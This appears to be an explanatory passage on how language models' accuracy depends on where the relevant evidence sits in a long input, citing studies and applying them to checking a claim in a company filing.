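Models of the same size can have very different position curves, depending on their training data. *LongCrafter* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares copies of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B trained on five datasets, with 2,000 examples from each, on finding the gold document among 20. Copies trained on the researchers' own dataset, whose answers quote the evidence for each step, were almost perfect at every position. The others got worse as the gold document moved later, with accuracy falling to about 71 percent for one copy of Llama and 40 percent for one copy of Qwen.

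Position effects also vary by task, and both Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B showed larger effects in claim verification than in question answering. Qwen3-8B had a gap of 3.5 points on English questions, but its score on FEVEROUS claims fell by 25 points when the evidence moved from the start to the middle of 4,096 tokens. Qwen3-32B had a gap of 2.8 points on the questions. On the claims, it scored 80 percent with evidence at the start of 4,096 tokens and 70 percent with evidence at the end.

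One likely reason is that a model answering a question can often copy a name or date from the gold document, while a model checking a claim has to compare it with the evidence. A model that misses the evidence still has to choose a label, and it may choose the same one nearly every time. The prompts also differed.

The small position gaps in recent models may not hold for a company filing, mainly because of input length. The 20-document inputs in *Lost in the Middle* averaged about 2,900 tokens. If the newer inputs are similar in length, the pump maker's filing is about 18 times as long. Llama-3.1-70B showed almost no position effect at 2,048 tokens but a drop of about 19 points at 8,192. GPT-5.2's two-point gap on short inputs is therefore weak evidence that it would verify the marine-division claim equally well wherever the table appeared in the filing.
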